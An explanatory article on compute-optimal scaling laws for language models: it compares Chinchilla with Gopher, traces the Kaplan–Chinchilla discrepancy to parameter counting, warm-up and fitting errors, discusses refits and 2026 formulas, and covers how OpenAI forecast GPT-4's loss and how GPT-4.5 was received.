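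The popular ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter may not apply to every dataset. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explanatory essay, points out that Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the exponents are the same across datasets, but did not argue this for the constants. A dataset with fewer duplicates, for example, might have a different best ratio. The essay therefore recommends training at least three to five small models to find the best split between parameters and tokens for one compute budget, then scaling up from there. It also reports that later researchers found a ratio of about 20 on The Pile, which gave the rule some independent support.

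The fitted formula gives a much higher ratio, about 60 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute, and the ratio rises with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an error in the original fit, and their refit gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) counted the models' parameters in three different ways, and the ratio stayed near 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 as the rule of thumb.

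### The test against Gopher

Chinchilla has the same 80-layer design as Gopher but half the width. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size. It trained on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions. For example, 30 percent of its text came from books, instead of 27 percent.

| Test | What it asks for | Chinchilla | Gopher |
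|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench | A mix of 62 tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h | Answers to high-school English exams | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | Facts, without looking them up | 72.3 | 61.3 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed facts, without looking them up | 35.5 | 28.2 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible ending of a passage | 80.8 | 79.2 |
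| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure more than a year early.

Chinchilla beat Gopher by a wide margin on exams and factual recall, but by little or not at all on common sense. It scored 11 percentage points higher on TriviaQA with a quarter of the parameters. Gopher evidently had the capacity to store more facts but had not been trained on enough text to learn them.

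The few tasks on which Chinchilla did worse than Gopher were mostly formal, including college mathematics and formal logic on MMLU and mathematical induction on BIG-bench. On the two MMLU subjects, both models scored between 32 and 37 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so these differences may be noise.

Chinchilla's lower loss also made no difference to how often it produced offensive text unprompted. An automatic classifier gave 25,000 Chinchilla samples an average toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher.

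Hoffmann and colleagues urged caution about the tests that measure how well a model predicts text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of The Pile, but it had trained on over four times as much text, so test passages were more likely to have leaked into its training data. Its loss was typically about 4 percent lower than Gopher's, but 16 percent lower on a set of old books from Project Gutenberg. Leakage could explain part of that larger gap, because Chinchilla had trained on three quarters of DeepMind's book collection and Gopher on only about a seventh. DeepMind had tried to remove training documents that overlapped with the tests, but the team still put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where it considered leakage less of a concern.

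The comparison is also imperfect because the two models differed in more than their size and amount of text. For Chinchilla, DeepMind switched to a better optimizer, AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and slightly changed the tokenizer. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the extra precision together clearly beat the old set-up. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from better training methods, but the published results don't show how much.

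By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla also used 17 percent more training compute than Gopher, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 5.04 × 10²³. According to the fitted formula, that much extra compute lowers the loss by only about 0.006, a tenth of the predicted gap between the models. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is better controlled because the team used the same settings for both models, and its result was in the same direction.

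Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales. The comparison shows that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion, but not whether 40 or 100 billion would have been better still.

Google's PaLM, which came out shortly after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and was trained with four to five times Chinchilla's compute. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that PaLM outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, as their methods predicted, even though it was far from compute-optimal. The formula gives PaLM a loss of 1.92, slightly below Chinchilla's 1.94. For the same compute as PaLM, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.89.

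### A compute-optimal trillion

Hoffmann and colleagues also calculated how much compute and text would make a given model size the best choice. In the table below, the compute and the first column of tokens come from their training-curve method, and the last column comes from their fitted formula.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Tokens | Tokens by the fitted formula |
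|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ | 1/29,968 | 8.0 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 1/46 | 205.1 billion | 410.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
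| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221.3 | 21.2 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,515.9 | 216.2 trillion | 1,425.5 trillion |

By the Chinchilla law, every large dense model of the time was far too big for its compute budget. A model of GPT-3's size needed about 12 times the compute that OpenAI had used, and one slightly smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG needed 40 times what Microsoft and Nvidia had used. A dense model with a trillion parameters needed 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was beyond any developer's reach in 2022, and 21.2 trillion tokens, about nine times the size of MassiveText. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* credits the law with an industry-wide turn towards smaller models and longer training, and says that model sizes peaked in early 2022, just before the law appeared.

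Grok 4's training run has since used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be enough to train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters on about 40 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter.

The lower rows of the table are very uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues described the methods' estimates as similar, but for a trillion parameters the fitted formula gives more than four times as many tokens as the training curves do. The compute budget for a trillion-parameter model is also over 40,000 times the largest of the nine budgets in their experiments.

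The team saw signs that the power law might not hold when extrapolated so far. It fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the points on the training-curve envelope, and found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than at low compute. If this slowdown continues, the best models for large budgets would be smaller than the table suggests and need even more text.

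The experiments also covered only training runs of less than one epoch. The law therefore assumes that every token is new, and the 21.2 trillion tokens in the table are all unique. Chinchilla itself slightly exceeded the one-epoch limit. It trained on only about 60 percent as many tokens as MassiveText contains, but it went through the web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. A developer with less text than the table requires would have to repeat much more of it, and the 2022 experiments give no estimate of how that would affect the model's performance.

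## Why the two scaling laws disagreed, and how well the second holds

With 100 times the compute, a model should have 29 times as many parameters under the Kaplan law and about 10 times as many under the Chinchilla law. Both laws came from careful experiments on similar transformers. In 2024 two groups traced most of the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues had measured and trained their smallest models. Errors at the lower end of a fitted power law change its slope on a log-log plot, which also shifts its predictions for much larger models.

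### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of training. In the 2020 study, the learning rate fell over 131 billion tokens, so it had hardly fallen at the intermediate points the team used to estimate the loss from shorter training. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a mismatch raises the final loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

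Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation on five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. If the explanation were right, matching each run's schedule to its length should have lowered the exponent for N. Instead, the exponent rose from 0.46 with one schedule per model size, as in the 2020 study, to 0.49 with six runs per size, each with a matched schedule.

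A much larger test found a small change in the expected direction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Matching the schedules lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. They later reached 0.50, the Chinchilla value, with a learning rate that never fell after its initial rise. Lowering the learning rate still produces a better model, and the benefit grows with scale, but it has little effect on which model size is best. The original explanation therefore accounts for a difference of a few hundredths, while the two laws' exponents differ by more than 0.2.

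### Parameters left out of the count

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding matrix out of both the parameter count and the compute. They also left out the model's last layer, probably because it shared its parameters with the embedding matrix. Looking up a token's row in the embedding matrix takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer does a full matrix multiplication to turn the final list of numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

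In a small model, this last layer holds most of the parameters. The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has 5.2 million parameters with the layer and 0.3 million without it. For the largest model, the difference is only 8 percent. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rises 174-fold with the layer and 2,500-fold without it, so leaving it out makes the best model size seem to grow much faster than it does.

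Pearce and Song worked out the effect algebraically. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, their embedding parameters rise in proportion to the width and the rest in proportion to its cube. Embedding parameters therefore grow as the cube root of the others. For DeepMind's models, with M as the number of non-embedding parameters, the fitted relation is:

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

A model with a million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings, while one with a billion has another 47 million embedding parameters, or about 5 percent more.

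Under the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for N is β/(α+β), where α and β measure how fast the loss falls as parameters and tokens increase. When a model is so small that most of its parameters are embeddings, N grows only as the cube root of M, so a researcher who counts M instead of N finds α/3 in place of α. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's data, this raises the exponent from 0.51 to 0.76. The exponent gradually returns to 0.51 as models get larger. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across the range of sizes in the 2020 study and, like Kaplan and colleagues, fitted a single power law to them. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's own.

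This calculation assumes the Chinchilla formula, so it shows that the two studies' results are compatible but not that the second law is right. The experiments are more independent evidence. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found nearly the same with transformers of only two layers. The exponent was 0.74 without embeddings, and parameters and tokens grew at almost equal rates when embeddings were included.

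### Warm-up and batch size

The Kaplan law's exponent of 0.73 includes a correction. The raw measurement was 0.88, which Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce and explain.

Another cause was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises to its maximum. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, less than a tenth of that warm-up. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. This made the best number of tokens appear too high at small compute budgets, so it seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose, and most of the extra compute seemed best used for adding parameters. Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up to one token per parameter.

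The other cause was the batch size, which was about half a million tokens. At small budgets, a compute-optimal run had only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's smoothing settings for each model size. Their batches ranged from 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

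They made most of the changes one on top of another, on two collections of web text:

| Change | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2020 method) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

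How much each cause contributes depends partly on the order in which the changes are made. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the old parameter count and warm-up, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.72, almost exactly that of the published Kaplan law. Pearce and Song started from that law and attributed nearly all the remaining gap to the parameter count, whereas Porian and colleagues also attributed a substantial share to the warm-up. Both groups agree that the parameter count was the largest cause.

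All these problems shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training, and the optimizer's settings matter less. If Kaplan and colleagues had worked at a larger scale, they might well have found the later law. Extending their uncorrected trend line to Chinchilla's compute budget gives a model of almost 4 trillion parameters, more than 50 times Chinchilla's size. The tuned experiments, on models with less than a billion parameters, give a size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. Porian and colleagues tuned on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards that ratio, though their checks suggest any such effect was small.

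### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla study also had an error, in the last of its three methods, which fitted one formula to the losses of all the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat this fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart that shows each run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all of which had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

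| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss of a perfect predictor) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A (size of the parameter term) | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α (exponent of the parameter term) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B (size of the token term) | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (exponent of the token term) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

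The large change in B means little by itself, because B is poorly determined and a higher β largely offsets it. The change in β matters more, because it makes the exponent for N consistent with DeepMind's other two methods.

Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported far too narrow an interval for the exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it should be about 50 times as wide, and estimated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors then identified the mistake. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. The program also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved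 from their starting points.

The refit makes the Chinchilla study more consistent. For Chinchilla's budget, the new constants give a best size of about 73 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion that DeepMind chose. They also imply that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens, which is much closer to the training-curve method's 21 trillion than the original formula's 94 trillion was. However, they shrink the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla from about 0.06 to 0.03, which leaves more of Chinchilla's measured advantage to be explained by other causes, such as its better optimizer.

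### Formulas proposed in 2026

Even with the right constants, the formula only approximately describes the data. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with the formula, with a small neural network and with kernel regression, a standard method that predicts each point from similar ones. Over 20 random splits, they fitted each to 80 percent of the runs and tested it on the rest. The neural network and kernel regression had little more than half the formula's average squared error. Yet the neural network gave exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, so the better fit did not overturn the Chinchilla law. The test is also easy for flexible methods, because the held-out runs lay among those used for fitting, whereas a developer needs predictions for runs much larger than any so far.

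Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested predictions of that kind. The Chinchilla formula adds a parameter term to a token term, which implies that a given amount of extra text lowers the loss equally for a small model and a large one. The Meta team measured how the loss changed across hundreds of runs and found that extra text generally helped larger models more. Kaplan and colleagues had allowed for such an interaction in one of their formulas, but in a way that tied the two exponents together. The new formula, which the team calls the Skaling law, keeps the exponents separate and adds one constant, k:

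loss = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. The team fitted both formulas to smaller runs and predicted the losses of larger ones, using a public collection called Farseer and a set of its own.

| Runs to predict | Average error, Chinchilla formula | Average error, Skaling |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.5% | 0.5% |
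| Farseer, more tokens | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Farseer, both (up to 25 billion parameters) | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Meta's runs, larger models | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Meta's runs, more tokens | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Meta's runs, both (up to 10.8 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 0.7% |

These errors matter more than they seem to, because doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent. The new formula is clearly better when only the model or only the dataset grows. The evidence is weaker for the largest runs. The two formulas do about equally well on the seven runs that reach up to 25 billion parameters, and the big improvement in the last row is based on only three runs. On the original Chinchilla data, k is closer to 1 and the Skaling law predicts no better than the old formula.

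The Skaling law's most practical advantage may be that fitting it takes less compute. Videau and colleagues also fitted both formulas to runs using about a tenth of the compute, with only small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly. The Skaling law's error on the largest Farseer runs was then 1.5 percent, while the Chinchilla formula's rose to 9.8 percent.

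Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take almost the opposite approach and remove freedom from the formula. They argue that the general workings of transformers fix the exponents, while data and design affect only the constants in front. In their account, the loss from insufficient training falls as the cube root of the number of steps, because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The losses from limited width and limited depth each fall in inverse proportion to that dimension. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so in a well-proportioned model these two losses together fall as the cube root of N:

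loss = a / N^(1/3) + b / D^(1/3) + E

With equal exponents, the best parameter and token counts grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter is (b/a)³ at every budget. Because b/a is cubed, a 10 percent error in it changes the result by about a third.

This is still a hypothesis. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary, the Farseer runs gave 0.30 for parameters and 0.35 for tokens. Both are close to one third, but the parameter exponent is about three standard errors below it. Barkeshli and colleagues found evidence for and against the hypothesis. They found power laws even in models trained on random walks through a network of points, data that contains no power laws, which suggests a general mechanism. But the parameter exponent fell from about 1 to 0.5 as they moved from very simple artificial text to real text.

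### Similar growth rates, different ratios

| Fit | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 0.51 | About 20 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 0.48 | Not given |
| Liu and Gore, Chinchilla data | 0.51 | 36 |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer | 0.52 | 21 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | About 0.55 | Falls as compute grows |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs | About 0.46 | Rises as compute grows |
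| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | 0.52 | 11 to 22 |

The exponents for N all lie between 0.46 and 0.55, well below Kaplan's 0.73. Researchers who use different data, formulas and fitting methods therefore agree that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates, though they do not agree that the rates are exactly equal. Barkeshli and colleagues found a possible exception, an exponent of 0.42, using a different scheme for setting a network's starting values and learning rates, but only in models with two and four layers.

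The best ratio of tokens to parameters is much less certain. Liu and Gore's figure of 36 applies to models with ideal proportions, while their simpler fit to the same Chinchilla runs, using only N and D, implies about 24. For Pythia, a family of open models, they estimate 60, give or take 38, and suspect that its large fixed batch size raised the number. MiniCPM is a family of small Chinese models whose developers found a higher ratio than DeepMind had and credited better model designs, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and got results close to the Chinchilla law. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues got 0.52. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat some of this fairly small dataset.

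The best ratio of tokens to parameters is hard to measure partly because the loss barely changes near it. By the refitted formula, training a model with Chinchilla's compute at 36 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the loss by only about 0.001. Differences in how the best ratio changes with scale could matter more. On the Farseer data, the best ratios given by the Skaling law and the Chinchilla formula already differ about tenfold at ten times the compute of the largest runs.

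### The compute saved by changing laws

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute developers saved by switching from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law. They assumed that DeepMind's original formula gives the true loss, and used it to calculate the loss of a model with the Kaplan law's proportions. They then calculated how much compute a model with the best proportions would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This was the second-largest gain they found up to that year, far behind the 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

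The saving grows with scale because the two laws' recommendations move further apart. The middle column below uses Gundlach and colleagues' formula, and the last column repeats the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving, original constants | Saving, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10²² | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
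| 10²³ | 7.3-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 18-fold | 7.8-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 46-fold | 17-fold |

The original constants give almost no saving around 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range of the 2020 experiments, because the two laws recommend similar sizes there. Gundlach and colleagues approximate the growth of the saving above roughly 10²³ FLOP as C^0.51, or about threefold for every tenfold increase in compute. Their full formula rises more slowly at first, by a factor of 2.4 from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

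These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed the Kaplan law exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. GPT-3 was smaller than the law implied, so OpenAI wasted less compute than the table suggests. By the same calculation, a model with the best proportions could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of its compute under the original constants, or about 60 percent under the refitted ones.

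## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5: planning a training run from small experiments

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, it predicted the model's final loss. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws are general guides to splitting a compute budget. But to make a forecast like OpenAI's, a developer needs a curve fitted to training runs that use its own text, tokenizer and methods, because the constants in a scaling law depend on all of them.

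### From a compute budget to a predicted loss

Suppose a developer's chips and schedule allow a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer starts with much smaller budgets, trains models of several sizes at each one, and keeps the model with the lowest loss. If the models behaved as the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts, the results would be:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best N | D | Loss | Loss above the floor of 1.82 |
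|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 81 million | 2.1 billion | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| 10¹⁹ | 262 million | 6.4 billion | 2.93 | 1.11 |
| 10²⁰ | 854 million | 19.5 billion | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10²⁵ (predicted) | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 0.09 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the last column by about 0.66. The full run is four tenfold increases in compute beyond the largest small run, so the value in that column falls from 0.49 to 0.09, and the predicted loss is 1.91. The best N and D also follow power laws, which the developer can extend to choose the model size and the amount of text for the full run.

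A real developer doesn't know the floor and has to estimate it from the same few runs. If the developer ignores the floor and fits a plain power law to the results at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted loss for the full run is 1.54, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

The developer then trains the large model and compares its loss with the prediction. Even small misses matter at this scale. If the final loss is 2.00 instead of the predicted 1.91, the model has only matched what the curve predicts for about a fortieth of the compute. A miss of that size would suggest a bug, bad data or poorly chosen settings.

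These small runs, with five model sizes at each of the four budgets, would together take about 0.06 percent of the full run's compute.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run as large as GPT-4's leaves no room for extensive tuning of the model itself. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behaved predictably across a wide range of sizes. It fitted this curve to the losses of smaller models:

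L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor, and b is negative because loss falls as compute rises. The smaller models were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used no partial results from the large run, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, and still used this test for GPT-4.5 two years later. *GPT 4.5*, a set of annotated notes on that model, quotes a discussion in which the team explained that test text must not resemble the training text too closely, or a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter.

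OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working code. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and the formula used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Like the loss, the left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and rises as successes become rarer. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to chart, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

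The method needs a measurable pass rate from every small model, so OpenAI could apply it only to problems that each of them sometimes solved. It can't forecast an ability that small models lack completely.

Hindsight Neglect showed another limit of extrapolating from smaller models. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when luck made a good bet lose or a bad one win. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, and it had won a place in a competition for such tasks. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

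OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware and dataset, citing competition and safety. Even its loss chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can see that the forecast succeeded, but they can't refit the curve or judge whether OpenAI divided compute well between parameters and tokens.

The widely repeated figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is unconfirmed. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) attributes it to outside experts as an upper estimate. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, which is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The essay also cites reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at 33 percent of peak speed, which gives 2.0 × 10²⁵. These estimates agree closely, but both rest on unofficial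 figures that may come from the same leak. If the figures are right, GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 46 training tokens per active parameter, more than twice the Chinchilla ratio.

### How far small experiments can predict

Researchers outside OpenAI have found test scores harder to predict. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, adapted OpenAI's formula for pass rates and added a floor. They applied it to the open Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using pass rates on a sample of 128 grade-school mathematics problems. They then tried to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from the results of those trained with less. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute,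 whereas OpenAI had made its predictions from models with a thousandth.

The two results are compatible because the setups differed. OpenAI had designed its training methods to be predictable and left out problems its formula could not handle, while Schaeffer and colleagues used a random sample and models someone else had trained. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting from the probability each model assigned to a correct written solution. The constants in this second formula stayed stable even when they fit it only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its forecasts were about as accurate overall as those from the first.

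Losses can also be hard to predict if the small models are badly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, the results showed no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

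Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size equally lightly, the small models will therefore look worse than they should, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Porian and colleagues had found the same kind of error in the Kaplan law.

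The 2026 results are encouraging for researchers with little money, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics card. But they don't show that such models can replace large runs, since the test model was only eight times the size of the largest model used to fit the curve. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when a developer extends the curve further. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which design improves with scale, and relying less on them to predict an exact loss.

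### GPT-4.5 and the case against larger pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model yet and attributes its gains to more compute and data, along with improvements in design and optimization. OpenAI gave no parameter or token count. Kahn reports outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, but like the figure for GPT-4, these are unconfirmed.

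According to the discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's convention was to use about 100 times as much compute for each whole number in the GPT series, and it aimed for ten times GPT-4's compute for the half step to GPT-4.5. No single cluster of chips was large enough, so OpenAI trained the model across several. It prepared with what the team called "a number of very large de-risking runs", which suggests that small experiments alone had not given it enough confidence.

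GPT-4.5 competed with a new kind of model. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the scaling laws in the preceding sections describe only that stage. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In late 2024 OpenAI had begun to release reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do so in post-training through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours those that succeed. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with its earlier general model, GPT-4o, and with a small reasoning model, o3-mini:

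| Test | What it asks for | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes for bugs in real software | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| MMMLU | Exam questions in many languages | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

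GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by a wide margin on factual knowledge. But the far cheaper o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and fixing software. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and within two months it announced it would withdraw the model from its API.

Many people took this to mean that larger pre-training had stopped producing gains. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) pointed to enormous costs, a shrinking supply of good data and diminishing returns. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant it to be GPT-5 but had not seen enough across-the-board improvement to justify the name.

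In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen whether returns were tailing off. Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns." Chen said that OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected. OpenAI published no numbers to support this at the time.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tried to check from outside OpenAI whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its compute would predict. It fitted a trend to the test scores of eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another and so probably used similar training methods. It then extended the trend to ten times its estimate of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. This is only weak evidence against the claim that pre-training had stopped working, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from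 two years of progress in post-training. A fair test would compare the base models, which have only been through pre-training, but OpenAI had not released them.

Chen and the critics could both be right, because the scaling laws predict small returns. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times GPT-4's estimated compute would lower the loss by about 0.03, or 1.5 percent. A model could match that forecast and still disappoint someone paying 15 times as much to use it. The critics also had a point about data. The GPT-4.5 team said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that it was now limited by a shortage of some kinds of text.

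### Reinforcement learning, and a loss that kept falling

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the series' pattern of hundredfold increases would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

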